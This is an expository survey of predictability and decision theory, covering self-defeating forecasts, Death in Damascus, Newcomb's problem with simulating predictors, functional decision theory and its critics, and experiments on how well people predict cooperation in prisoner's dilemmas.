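Donald MacKay argued in 1960 that a difficulty arises even if she doesn't want to be contrary. If a scientist could calculate her next choice from the state of her brain, and she came to believe the prediction, her brain would change and would no longer be in the state the scientist had used. MacKay concluded that the prediction may be correct for onlookers, but that she is not obliged to accept it until she has made up her mind.

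Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that a chooser can make herself unpredictable without being told the prediction. He considers a chooser who cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about anything else at stake. She has all the information that the predictor has about her, and can work out what it implies before she must choose. If it implied that she would take one box, she would take both, and vice versa. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or none. The predictor can't avoid this by allowing for her contrariness, since she knows about that too and can repeat the calculation.

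Scriven draws a conclusion about track records from this. Suppose that a mysterious instrument predicts people's choices perfectly during a trial period. Until the trial is over, nobody has good reason to rely on its readings, so the readings are not part of the information from which anyone can rationally predict. Afterwards they are. If the chooser has all the predictor's information, she can now read the instrument as well and do the opposite. The instrument's perfect record would then be no guide to its accuracy in her case. (She can't defeat everybody, though. With two options and two predictors who disagree, one of them must be right.)

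In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that Scriven had tacitly assumed that the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations. The predictor has to calculate what the chooser will calculate, so the work it needs to do depends on how much she can do. To copy the prediction, she has to repeat the predictor's work, so her task also grows with its abilities. Lewis and Richardson see no reason to believe that both can finish. If only the predictor can, the chooser never learns the prediction and the predictor is right. If only she can, the predictor has to guess.

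Their objection does not defeat all of Scriven's argument. For every predictor, some possible chooser can evade it, though for every chooser, some possible predictor can foresee what she does. Scriven wanted to show that one chooser could evade every possible predictor, but that would follow only if both chooser and predictor could finish their calculations, or if the chooser could calculate forever.

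A predictor that has to show its forecast to the chooser can fail even if it can calculate without limit. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst describes a simple device that turns on a green light if someone feeds it the prediction "Red", and a red light if someone feeds it "Green". He then imagines that an intelligence with unlimited calculating power, which knows the laws of nature and the past state of the universe, has to give the device a prediction. If the laws are deterministic, the intelligence should be able to foresee everything, yet any prediction it feeds into the device will be false. Dorst says this is not really a paradox, since it shows only that the intelligence and the device can't interact in this way, but he still wants to know why they can't.

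Dorst discusses two answers by the philosopher Jenann Ismael. Her more recent one is that no intelligence inside the universe can know certain facts about its initial conditions. Her earlier one, which Dorst defends, relies on the view that laws of nature are patterns in everything that ever happens. On that view, the device's later behavior helps determine what the laws are, so an intelligence that is going to meet the device can't already know those laws. Both answers concern an intelligence in the same world as the device. An observer outside the universe could predict both the announced forecast and the light that would prove it wrong.

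A forecast that stays secret also avoids the problem. Somebody could feed "Red" into the device and write "Green" on paper that nobody inserts. The forecast of Newcomb's predictor stays secret as long as the closed box stays closed and the chooser can't work out what is in it. A person who would defy any forecast she saw may still be easy to predict when she sees none.

A revealed forecast can also come true even when the person who reads it tries to falsify it. Alvin Goldman's *Actions, predictions, and books of life* (1968) describes such a case, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Future Perfect* (2012). A man finds a book that records his whole life and decides to refute it by not doing what it lists for a certain minute. While looking up an old memory in the book, he falls into a reverie. When he comes to, he thinks the minute has passed and he has won. He turns the pages to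 check and finds himself reading a statement that he is reading that very sentence. It is the entry for the present minute, the one he had meant to refute. The prediction comes true only because he is distracted at the right moment, and a book he consulted every day would need many such accidents to remain accurate.

Predictions that give probabilities have more room to be correct after the chooser sees them, but they can still fail. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a machine that is 99 per cent accurate about a man called Bob as long as he doesn't see its predictions. Once Bob sees the probability that he will do something, he is certain to do it if that probability is below one half and certain not to do it otherwise, so no probability that the machine shows him can be correct.

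If Bob's response changed smoothly with the announced probability, some announcement would be correct. For example, if he did the thing with probability 1 − q on hearing a probability q, an announcement of 0.5 would be true. *Fixed points and free will* makes the general point that a person can defy every such announcement only if their response is discontinuous, and adds that physics, as we understand it, seems to exclude true discontinuities. But an announcement of 0.5 would be of little use to anyone trying to predict what Bob would do. The machine was right about him 99 per cent of the time when he couldn't see its predictions, and now it could do no better than a coin toss.

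### Death in Damascus

A chooser can get into Bob's position without seeing any forecast, just by noticing which way she is leaning. The standard example is Death in Damascus, which also comes from Gibbard and Harper. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, and he knows he will die if Death is in the same city. He also knows that Death goes by an appointment book, which was written weeks earlier from very reliable forecasts of where people will be.

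Suppose that the forecast is right with probability 0.9, whichever city he goes to, and let p be his credence that he will be in Damascus. He then has a credence of 0.9 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8 × p, that Death will be there. CDT tells him to treat Death's location as something his choice can't affect. The chance of survival that it assigns to each city therefore depends on his present leaning:

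| Credence that he will be in Damascus | Credence that Death will be there | Survival in Damascus, under CDT | Survival in Aleppo, under CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The more confident he is that he will stay in Damascus, the better Aleppo looks, and vice versa. The two cities look equally good only at p = 0.5. If he adjusts his leaning a little at a time, he will settle at that point, but if he reverses his plans whenever the other city looks better, he may swing back and forth forever. This instability does not arise under EDT, because his chance of survival is 0.1 given either act, whatever p is, so he is always indifferent.

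Causal theorists disagree about what the man should do at p = 0.5. Brian Skyrms, whose model of deliberation Huttegger adapted, treats it as an equilibrium, a state of indecision that further thought gives him no reason to leave. Frank Arntzenius argued in 2008 that rational deliberation should end in such an equilibrium, and that the theory's advice then concerns what credences he should have about his acts, not which act to perform. James Joyce argued in 2012 that a follower of CDT should not act until he has considered what his own leanings indicate about where Death will be. Once he has done so and reached p = 0.5, he may pick either city. All three views require the man to have credences about his own acts, but some philosophers deny that anyone can have such credences while still deliberating.

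The man can learn almost nothing from the resting point about how good Death's forecasts are. It is 0.5 whether they are right 60 per cent or 99 per cent of the time, as long as the figure is the same for both cities. If they were right for 90 per cent of the people who stay in Damascus but only 70 per cent of those who go to Aleppo, it would move to one third. Even then, the man would have calculated the resting point from the two accuracies, so he couldn't use it as evidence about them.

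A credence of 0.5 doesn't make him hard to predict either. When he has no preference and just picks, a habit he hasn't noticed may decide his choice, and Death may already know about it. The man can think it equally likely that Death is in Damascus or Aleppo and still have a credence of 0.9 that Death is in whichever city he ends up in. To lower the second credence to 0.5, he would have to choose by tossing a coin whose result Death couldn't foresee. Scriven recommends the same method to a chooser who can't work out the prediction. With n options, a truly random choice gives the predictor one chance in n of being right.

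### Working out the forecast

In the standard version of Newcomb's problem, the closed box hides the forecast, but a chooser may be able to infer the forecast if she knows what kind of chooser she is and what rule the predictor applies to that kind. If the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone of her kind, she can work out from this knowledge what the closed box contains, and EDT then recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

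Knowing the forecast can cost her money, as we can see from kind B in the earlier example, the 200 people for whom the predictor always forecast one-boxing. Suppose that it now publishes its method, and that everyone in kind B is willing to take both boxes once they know that the closed one is full:

| Kind B | Take one box | Take both boxes | Closed boxes | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
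| Before the method is public | 110 | 90 | All full | $1,000,450 |
| First round afterwards | 0 | 200 | All full | $1,001,000 |
| Once the predictor has new data | 0 | 200 | All empty | $1,000 |

In the first round after publication, the members gain a little from knowing the forecast, and the predictor is wrong about all of them. It then learns how they choose and starts forecasting two-boxing. They can still work out the forecast, but they learn only that the closed box is empty.

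A predictor that examines each chooser separately could leave the box empty for a follower of EDT who can work out any forecast about herself. If it forecast one-boxing, she would know that the box was full and take both, so the forecast would be wrong. Only a forecast of two-boxing can be right, and it leaves her with $1,000. Another follower of EDT, who can't work out the forecast but trusts the predictor's record, will take one box. A predictor that foresees this will fill the box, so she leaves with $1 million. A follower of CDT takes both boxes in either case and loses nothing by knowing more.

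The better-informed chooser would also get the million if she were someone who takes only one box even when she knows that it is full. A few philosophers recommend being such a person, but most followers of EDT and CDT would say that she is giving up $1,000 for nothing. She might do better not to work out the forecast, provided the predictor could tell that she wouldn't. If she decides this only after the boxes are in place, her decision can't affect what is in them.

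Some philosophers doubt that the chooser can reason this way. In *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, Gaifman (1999) compares puzzles about rational choice with paradoxes about truth, such as a sentence that declares itself false. He proposes a principle of acyclicity, which blocks such self-referential reasoning. The encyclopedia entry *Self-Prediction* presents an older argument that a person can't know now what she will decide only later. If that is right, a chooser who fully trusted the predictor could not work out its forecast and still have a decision to make. Neither argument rules out looking up what the predictor usually forecasts for philosophy students, because the chooser can do that without first settling what she will choose.

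In practice, she is unlikely to be certain that she has inferred the forecast correctly. If she would otherwise fall back on a record of 0.9 for both acts, the arithmetic is the same as for a chooser who suspects she is unusual. A follower of EDT would keep taking one box until she was about 99.9 per cent sure of her inference, and a predictor that knew how much she still doubted it could still expect her to one-box.

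## Predictors that run a copy or simulation of the chooser

Most of the predictors so far have relied on facts about people, such as their birthplace, their genes or what other philosophy students choose. A predictor might instead reproduce the chooser's reasoning, for example by running a detailed simulation of her before she enters the second room, or by making a copy of her and watching what the copy does.

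The difference matters when the chooser thinks of something unexpected. Suppose she invents a new argument for taking both boxes. A predictor that knows only that she studies philosophy would have made the same forecast whether or not she had thought of it. But if the predictor ran an accurate simulation of her, the simulated chooser also thought of the argument and found it just as persuasive. The simulated chooser would also have had the same headache, late change of mind or feeling of being unlike other people, so none of these gives the real chooser a reason to think she is an exception.

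She could be an exception only if something the simulation left out influenced her, such as an unexpected phone call. Neal therefore says that the predictor must know what is in both rooms as well as what is in her brain, and that the rooms must be isolated from the outside world.

### Accuracy over what the chooser would do

The measures of accuracy discussed earlier all count what people have done. Another measure gives, for each act the chooser could take, the probability that the forecast would be right if her reasoning had led her to that act. We suppose a change in her reasoning, not just in the final movement of her hand, so anything that reproduces the reasoning changes too.

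Two predictors with the same record can differ on this measure. Suppose 1,000 people face the boxes. Half are of kind C, 99 per cent of whom take one box, and half are of kind D, 99 per cent of whom take both. One predictor predicts that each person will do what most of their kind do. The other simulates each person, and each simulation has a 1 per cent chance of ending in the wrong choice.

| | Goes by the majority of each kind | Simulates each person |
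|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| R1 and R2, everyone | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 and 0.99 |
| Someone in kind C, if she had reasoned her way to one box | 1 | 0.99 |
| The same person, if she had reasoned her way to both | 0 | 0.99 |

For someone in kind D, the first predictor's last two figures are swapped. As in the earlier comparison, the first predictor's errors are clustered, while the second's are spread evenly.

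A chooser who sees only the record can't tell which of these predictors she faces, because the two fail equally often. Trials in which people chose by an arbitrary rule could distinguish them. For example, people could take one box if a sentence they had just made up had an odd number of letters. The first predictor would then be right about half the time, while the second would still be right 99 per cent of the time, provided its simulations were good enough to produce the same sentences.

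Even a predictor that simulates the chooser may do badly with some people. Neal expects that some choices depend on small details of memory or timing, so a slightly inaccurate simulation could make a different choice. If a chooser and her simulation each had an even chance of taking one box or both, independently of each other, the forecast would be no better than a coin toss. A chooser who knows that she wavers like this should trust the predictor less than its record suggests.

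### Functional decision theory

If the chooser doesn't know her own kind, EDT gives the same advice for both predictors in the table, because the probability of each forecast given each act is the same. CDT also gives the same advice for both, at least while the chooser is sure that she is the real person and that the boxes are already filled. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue that the difference between such predictors should matter. Their theory, FDT, treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. The chooser asks which output would give the best outcome, taking into account everything that depends on it, including other people's models of her.

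The first example in "Functional Decision Theory" is a prisoner's dilemma between a person and her exact psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) defects because her choice can't affect her twin's. Her twin does the same, so each gets $1,000. A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) reasons that her twin will reach the same conclusion she does, so she cooperates and each gets $1,000,000.

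The case is especially clear if the twins are identical computer programs with identical inputs. Unless one of them malfunctions, they can't choose differently, so the two outcomes in which only one defects will never happen. Leslie made a similar point in the 1991 paper in which a chooser faces the boxes twenty thousand times. He argued that someone with a perfect clone who kills a bird with a stone ensures that the clone kills one too, and he called this "quasi-causation".

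Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation subjunctive dependence and explain it with calculators. If two working calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, both add 6,288 and 1,048, both will show 7,336. Neither causes the other's result, but both results depend on the same sum. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colors have no such connection, and buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. An imperfect model of a person is like a calculator that sometimes makes mistakes, so the dependence is weaker but still there.

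On this view, a predictor's model of the chooser, if it is good, is something like a copy of her. FDT therefore assigns one-boxing and two-boxing the same values as EDT does, and recommends one-boxing. But a lesion that causes both smoking and cancer contains no model of anyone's reasoning, so FDT treats the correlation as merely statistical and recommends smoking.

Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction with an argument about binding promises. Before the forecast, a follower of CDT would gladly bind herself to take one box, because the predictor would then expect her to do so, but she would see no point in binding herself not to smoke, because this would not protect her from cancer. By the same test, a predictor that uses only birthplace is more like the lesion, since her promise would not change its forecast.

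FDT can therefore give opposite advice for the two predictors in the table. If the predictor simulates people, one-boxing is better by $979,000. If it classifies them by kind, its forecast would be the same however the chooser reasoned, so two-boxing is better by $1,000. If she can't tell which predictor she faces and averages the two results, weighted by her credences, she should take one box if her credence in simulation is above about one in 980.

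### The predictor that goes by nationality

The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that FDT treats predictors that run or represent the chooser's reasoning differently from those that don't. Suppose Scots tend to take one box, the English tend to take both, and the predictor goes by nationality. This predictor doesn't represent the chooser's reasoning, so on the most natural reading FDT recommends two-boxing. MacAskill says most ways of predicting people are like this. If so, FDT would recommend two-boxing in most Newcomb problems, even though the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to be a reason to accept the theory.

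Abram Demski, who commented on a draft, suggested that defenders of FDT could accept two-boxing in such cases. MacAskill answers that the theory would then lose much of its motivation, since the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. Several people who responded to the essay disagree, saying that a Scot's closed box is full because she is Scottish, so she should of course take the extra $1,000. One of them distinguishes evidential Newcomb problems, where the act is evidence about the forecast, from functional ones, where the forecast depends on the chooser's reasoning. This respondent thinks a follower of FDT should want to one-box only in functional problems.

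The same respondent points out that even a forecast based on nationality may depend on how the chooser reasons. Perhaps a tenth of Scots take both boxes because of a fairy tale they read as children. If we suppose that one of them had reasoned differently, we may have to suppose that the others had too. This would change the forecast only if Scots were otherwise almost evenly divided.

EDT also recommends two-boxing if the chooser knows her nationality and the predictor's rule. But EDT and FDT disagree when she doesn't know what the predictor looked at, because her choice may be good evidence about the forecast even though the forecast would have been the same if she had reasoned differently.

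MacAskill also objects that there is no sharp line between a lesion and a predictor. We can imagine a series of cases in which a simple physical process gradually becomes more like a mind making forecasts. At some point FDT's recommendation would have to switch from taking two boxes to taking one, perhaps because of a tiny physical change. A respondent replies that good advice often changes suddenly, as when a small rise in one hotel's price makes another the better choice. This answers the objection if dependence comes in degrees, but it requires a way to measure the degree, which Yudkowsky and Soares don't provide.

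### Whether the supposition makes sense

To apply FDT, the chooser has to consider what would happen if her decision function gave an output that it doesn't give. Since the function is a piece of mathematics, this is like supposing that 6,288 and 1,048 add up to something other than 7,336. Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that philosophers have no good account of such suppositions. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. If FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, the supposition that it recommends two-boxing would imply both that the closed box is empty and that it is full.

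Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they lack a satisfactory account and call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT, but they consider the difficulty technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about the possibility that an unproved conjecture is false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. Levinstein and Soares (2020) also rely on subjunctive dependence in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, where they use FDT to answer counterexamples to EDT and CDT.

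Schwarz asks why the chooser could not suppose instead that she is the kind of agent who takes one box, or the kind who takes both. That is an ordinary possibility, and it is enough to give the table's figures a clear meaning. We compare what the predictor would have forecast for a person who reasons her way to one box with what it would have forecast for someone otherwise like her who reasons her way to both.

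Even if the figures make sense, one can deny that they should affect the choice. Schwarz considers a chooser whose closed box is empty and asks what she would get if she took only that box. The natural answer is that she would get nothing, but he allows that if the predictor is very reliable, she would in another sense get a million, because the predictor would have foreseen her choice. A two-boxer can therefore accept that a simulating predictor's accuracy about what she would do is 0.99 for both acts, and still say that the contents of the box are now fixed.

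Schwarz also does not accept that followers of FDT do better. He gives the usual reply that two-boxers do better among people facing the same boxes. He also gives the example of a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, but who believes that his father followed FDT in the same situation. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have them. In this case, followers of FDT have much worse lives than followers of CDT.

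In MacAskill's most extreme example, the predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The chooser must take one of two open boxes. The right one is empty and costs $100. The left one is free, but the predictor put a deadly bomb in it if its simulation of her took the right one. She can see the bomb, and she reads in a note that the predictor expected her to take the right box. FDT still recommends the left box, because someone whose decision function gave that output would almost certainly never have found a bomb there. MacAskill thinks no theory should recommend an option that is certainly worse.

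Defenders of FDT reply that one should judge the policy by the odds before the forecast, when taking the left box saves $100 in all but one in a trillion trillion cases. Another respondent asks what the simulated chooser saw. If she also saw a bomb, anyone who sees a bomb has to consider that she may be the simulated chooser.

### Not knowing which one she is

Neal uses this kind of uncertainty to argue that even a follower of CDT should take one box when the predictor simulates her. He thinks predictors that sort people by their traits can be good, but only one that simulates their thoughts could be almost perfect. This is plausible if people who share every trait on the predictor's list still sometimes choose differently.

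No present technology comes close to simulating a person's thoughts. If the world obeyed classical physics, the predictor could in principle measure every molecule and calculate what the chooser would do. Quantum physics rules out perfect copying, because nothing can duplicate a quantum state without disturbing it. A good simulation might still be possible if thinking depends only on coarser features of the brain, but nobody knows whether it does. An AI running on an ordinary digital computer would be easy to copy exactly, but Neal doesn't count this as the standard problem, which is about human beings.

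Suppose that the predictor runs one very good simulation, that the simulated chooser is conscious, and that she can't tell whether she is the real one. Her choice has different effects in the two cases. If she is real, it determines which boxes she takes. If she is simulated, the boxes have not been filled yet, and her choice determines whether the million goes in. Neal assumes that either way she wants the real person to get as much money as possible, and sets out what the real person receives:

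| | She is real, and the simulation took one box | She is real, and the simulation took both | She is simulated, and the real person will take one box | She is simulated, and the real person will take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from one-boxing | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

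Two-boxing no longer dominates, because one-boxing is better in the last two columns. Let c be her credence that she is the simulated chooser. Under CDT, the expected gain from one-boxing is

c × 1,000,000 − (1 − c) × 1,000.

Neal sets c, the chooser's probability of being simulated, at 1/2 because there is one real chooser and one simulated chooser, and she can't tell which she is. Her expected gain from one-boxing is then $499,500. One-boxing is better whenever c is above 1/1,001, so she needs only a small suspicion that she is simulated.

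The predictor's accuracy, R, does not appear in this calculation. Under EDT, the gain is R × 999,000, or about $989,000 if R is 0.99. This is larger than the gain under CDT because EDT also counts what her choice indicates about the other chooser, while CDT counts only what her own choice causes. Both theories recommend taking one box here, so Neal concludes that the case can't help us decide between them. He also thinks it weakens a common argument for EDT, which relies on the strong intuition that one should take one box when the predictor is almost never wrong. If only simulation could make a predictor that accurate, CDT can explain the intuition.

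### Several simulations and a random choice

A predictor whose simulations are unreliable might run several and go by the majority. Neal works out what happens if there are three, and if the real chooser and all the simulated ones take one box with the same probability p, using a random device. The closed box is full if at least two of the simulated choosers take one box, which has probability

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

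The real chooser expects $1,000,000 × q from the closed box and $1,000 × (1 − p) from the open one. The total is highest when p is slightly below 1, at about 0.99983. If the real and simulated choosers all have a small chance of taking both boxes, the real one sometimes gets the extra $1,000, but the majority rarely changes, because two simulated choosers would have to take both boxes in the same trial.

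The gain over always taking one box is only about eight cents, but it would be larger if the open box held more. With $100,000 in it, the best value of p would be about 0.983, and the gain about $843. With one simulation there is no gain, because any chance of two-boxing lowers the probability of a full box by the same amount.

A chooser can reach the same value of p from the inside. With three simulated choosers and one real one, her credence that she is real is 1/4. If she is simulated, her choice matters only when the other two simulated choosers disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The gain from one-boxing is therefore

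(3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000 − (1/4) × 1,000.

This is zero when p is 0.99983. Two-boxing is better at a slightly higher p and one-boxing is better at a slightly lower one, so she has no reason to move away from this value. But the formula also gives −$250 when p is 0. If she is certain that all the others will take both boxes, her own choice can't change the majority, so she should take both too. A follower of CDT who started with that belief would have no reason to give it up.

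Her act is then no evidence about the forecast, as with the earlier choosers who chose at random, even though the predictor is wrong in only about one case in 6,000 at the best value of p.

### Consciousness and caring

Neal's argument for one-boxing under CDT assumes functionalism, the view that a process organised like a human mind would be conscious whatever it was made of. Someone who denies this may think the simulation would behave like her but experience nothing. Since she knows she has experiences, she can conclude she is real. Her c is then 0, and CDT recommends both boxes. Neal would treat such a predictor like one that bases its predictions on traits, though he doesn't argue for this. Her reasoning wouldn't fool the predictor, because the simulation would go through the same steps and also choose both boxes. EDT and FDT would still recommend one box, because neither recommendation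 depends on her being unsure whether she is real or simulated.

A chooser who is merely unsure about functionalism should usually still take one box under CDT. Suppose she thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the predictor used a conscious simulation, and so a 1 per cent chance that she is the simulation. One-boxing is then better by $9,010 in expectation. The same calculation applies if she doubts whether the predictor simulates people at all. One respondent to MacAskill's essay suggests that a predictor could be accurate without explicitly simulating anyone, but adds that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person might itself have to be conscious.

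The other assumption is that the simulated chooser cares what the real person wins. The simulation presumably ends soon after she chooses, so she will never spend the money. If she doesn't care about the real person, her choice makes no difference to her when she is simulated, so she should decide as if she were real. CDT then recommends taking both boxes, and EDT recommends taking one. If c is 1/2, CDT favours one-boxing as long as she values the real person's money at more than a thousandth of her own.

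Neal finds complete indifference bizarre, because the simulated chooser's thoughts are almost identical to the real person's and she can never be sure she is not that person. He also doubts that it is coherent, because people change from minute to minute, and someone who cared only about "me", and not about anyone who closely resembled her, would have no reason to care about her future self. In the discussion of MacAskill's bomb, however, one respondent says that people plausibly do have such values, and that a person who has them should take the right box, because the outcome matters to her only if she is real.

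The twins in Yudkowsky and Soares's example each want money only for themselves. Being unsure which twin she is therefore gives a follower of CDT no reason to cooperate, since defecting earns either twin an extra $1,000. Schwarz would keep CDT and change what the twins want. If each cared about the other as much as about herself, both would cooperate under CDT. Much less concern would be enough at these payoffs, because cooperating costs a twin $1,000 and gives the other $1,000,000.

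## How well people predict one another, and whether they know when they are right

People forecast one another's choices every day from conversation, appearance and reputation, though nobody can yet simulate another person's deliberation. Psychologists and economists have measured how accurate these forecasts are, mostly with the prisoner's dilemma. Their accuracy also matters to philosophers, because one well-known argument for keeping agreements depends on it.

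### Gauthier's translucent people

In his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier argued that even a purely self-interested person benefits from becoming disposed to cooperate with people who share that disposition. Such people could find each other and avoid the rest if everyone were transparent, but defectors could exploit them at will if everyone were opaque. Gauthier supposed that real people are translucent, meaning that others can judge whether they are disposed to cooperate more accurately than by guessing, but not with certainty.

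The payoffs determine how accurate the reading must be. Suppose two players get $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other player gets nothing. Cooperating costs a player $1 and gives the other player $2, whatever the other player does.

Suppose also that a share r of people are conditional cooperators, who cooperate when they judge that the other player is one too, and that everyone else always defects. Let a be the probability that a conditional cooperator recognises another one, and b the probability that she mistakes a defector for one. She gains $2 when another conditional cooperator recognises her and pays $1 whenever she cooperates herself, so she can expect

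1 + 2 × r × a − (r × a + (1 − r) × b) = 1 + r × a − (1 − r) × b.

A defector never pays the $1 and gains $2 when a conditional cooperator misreads him, so he can expect 1 + 2 × r × b. Conditional cooperation pays better when

a/b > (1 + r)/r.

Gauthier's own cooperators act only when the recognition is mutual, but with payoffs in these proportions his calculation leads to the same condition. If people read cooperators and defectors equally well, we can turn it into a minimum accuracy:

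| Share of conditional cooperators | a/b must exceed | Accuracy must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 0.917 |
| 25% | 5 | 0.833 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.750 |
| 75% | 2.33 | 0.700 |
| 90% | 2.11 | 0.679 |

Reading people slightly better than chance is therefore not enough, because the accuracy has to be above two thirds even if almost everyone is a conditional cooperator. EDT favours one-boxing at an accuracy of only 0.5005 because one-boxing gives up a thousandth of the large prize, whereas cooperating here gives up half of what the other player receives.

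### Strangers who talk before they play

In 1993, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan published an experiment that tested whether people can read each other this well. They put 99 students into groups of three strangers and let each group talk for 30 minutes. The students knew that they would then play a single prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two, for the payoffs above. Some groups were allowed to make promises, though nothing would enforce them. Each student chose privately, predicted how the other two would play against them, and said how confident they were in each prediction.

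About 74 per cent of the choices were cooperative. When students predicted cooperation they were right about 81 per cent of the time, and when they predicted defection they were right about 57 per cent of the time. These percentages correspond to the following counts:

| | Cooperated | Defected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to cooperate | 130 | 31 | 161 |
| Predicted to defect | 16 | 21 | 37 |
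| Total | 146 | 52 | 198 |

The students were right in 151 cases out of 198, or 76 per cent. Somebody who always guessed "cooperate" would have been right in 146, so the students made only five more correct predictions after half an hour of conversation.

The students did show real skill, however, which the hit rate doesn't reflect. They correctly predicted 89 per cent of the cooperative choices and 40 per cent of the defections. These two accuracies add up to 1.29, while always making the same guess would give 1. If a predictor in Newcomb's problem had an R1 of 0.89 and an R2 of 0.40, one-boxing would be worth $890,000 under EDT and two-boxing $601,000.

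The same skill may make people translucent in Gauthier's sense, but it is not enough for his conclusion. The students expected cooperation from 89 per cent of those who cooperated and from 60 per cent of those who defected, so the ratio of a to b is about 1.5. With these payoffs, his argument requires a ratio above 2, however many people are conditional cooperators. If we treat the 74 per cent who cooperated as the conditional cooperators, predictions this accurate would make their disposition benefit them only if cooperating gave the other player nearly four times what it cost the cooperator.

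### Later experiments

Jeannette Brosig repeated the experiment in Germany in 2002 with pairs who talked for ten minutes, and also found that they predicted each other better than chance. In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) reanalysed her data, ran three new studies, and combined the results with those of Frank's group and a 2012 study by Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt.

They measured skill by an odds ratio, which is the odds that a guesser predicts cooperation when facing a cooperator, divided by the same odds when facing a defector. The ratio equals 1 when the guesser's accuracy with cooperators and accuracy with defectors add up to 1, and is higher when they add up to more. A person can raise their hit rate, but not this ratio, by always making the more common guess.

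| Study | Predictions | Minutes of talk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 394 | 10 | 2.58 |
| Sparks and colleagues, first study | 168 | 25 | 0.90 |
| Sparks and colleagues, second study | 167 | 30 | 2.19 |
| Sparks and colleagues, third study | 283 | 10 to 20 | 4.00 |
| All six studies combined | 1,368 | 10 to 30 | 2.19 |

For comparison, the counts from Frank's experiment give an odds ratio of 5.5. The combined figure has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57, so it is unlikely to be luck, but the studies differed from each other by more than chance would explain. The first new study, which had the largest groups, of up to four people, found no skill. Sparks and colleagues suggest that people may read each other less well when more people share the conversation. The third study found the most skill apart from Frank's, and its players knew that their partners would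 learn what they had chosen.

An odds ratio of 2.19 indicates modest skill. Suppose that 70 per cent of people cooperate and that a guesser expects cooperation from 80 per cent of them. At this odds ratio, the guesser also expects cooperation from about 65 per cent of the defectors, and is right 67 per cent of the time. That is slightly worse than always guessing "cooperate", because the guesser expects defection from more cooperators than defectors. The combined odds ratio excludes people who announced that they would defect. Their partners always believed them, so including them would have raised the ratio.

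In all six studies, the players knew about the game while they were talking. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, instead had 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes before telling them about the game. Each student could keep $3 or transfer it to a partner, who would receive double. This gives payoffs of $9, $6, $3 and $0, in the same proportions as before.

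The students cooperated in 136 of 206 choices, or 66 per cent. Their partners guessed 109 of the 206 correctly, when chance would have given them about 108 and always guessing "cooperate" would have given them 136. The published totals imply that about 66 per cent of the "cooperate" guesses and 34 per cent of the "defect" guesses were correct, which are the base rates of the two choices. Partners' accuracy was about 0.58 when the student cooperated and 0.43 when the student defected, so the two figures add up to almost exactly 1.

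People who watched the conversations on video did little better. Those who didn't know about the game until afterwards were right in 228 cases out of 409, against an expected 210, and those who knew beforehand were right in 213 out of 411, against an expected 207. Six people guessed each choice, two who took part in the conversation and four who watched it on video, and they agreed no more than chance would produce. This suggests that there was no obvious sign of defection. An earlier study by David DeSteno and others had linked four gestures (crossing the arms, leaning back, touching the hands and touching the face) to less generous behaviour, but these gestures did not predict defection in the study by Manson and colleagues.

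Some people may even be worse than chance at choosing partners. In *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Myagkov and Orbell first recorded how often students cooperated with unknown partners, then let them pick partners from a group they could see. In the first round of experiments, 23 per cent of the most cooperative students attracted no partner, compared with 7 per cent of those who never cooperated. Myagkov and Orbell had expected random errors, so they ran a second round to check the result, and found 21 and 8 per cent. When the students bid for partners in an auction, they also tended to offer more for defectors. In Gauthier's terms, b would be larger than a. But only 13 students in the first round and 14 in the second cooperated more than twice in the five opening games, so the evidence about strongly cooperative people comes from a small group.

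### Dispositions and intentions

Someone who correctly predicts another person's choice may have detected a disposition that the person had before they met, or an intention that the person formed during their conversation. Newcomb's predictor can use only what is already present when it examines the chooser, and Gauthier's argument also concerns a standing disposition. An experiment in which people make promises and then keep them is weak evidence that people can detect either dispositions or intentions.

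He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, separated the two more carefully. They had pairs of students in Amsterdam play one prisoner's dilemma, again with payoffs in the proportions 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the baseline version, the partners met silently for ten seconds after choosing, and in a second version they met silently before choosing. In the restricted version, they talked for two minutes but could not make promises or say anything else that their choice could turn into a lie. In the unrestricted version, they could say anything. Afterwards, each student estimated the probability that the partner had cooperated.

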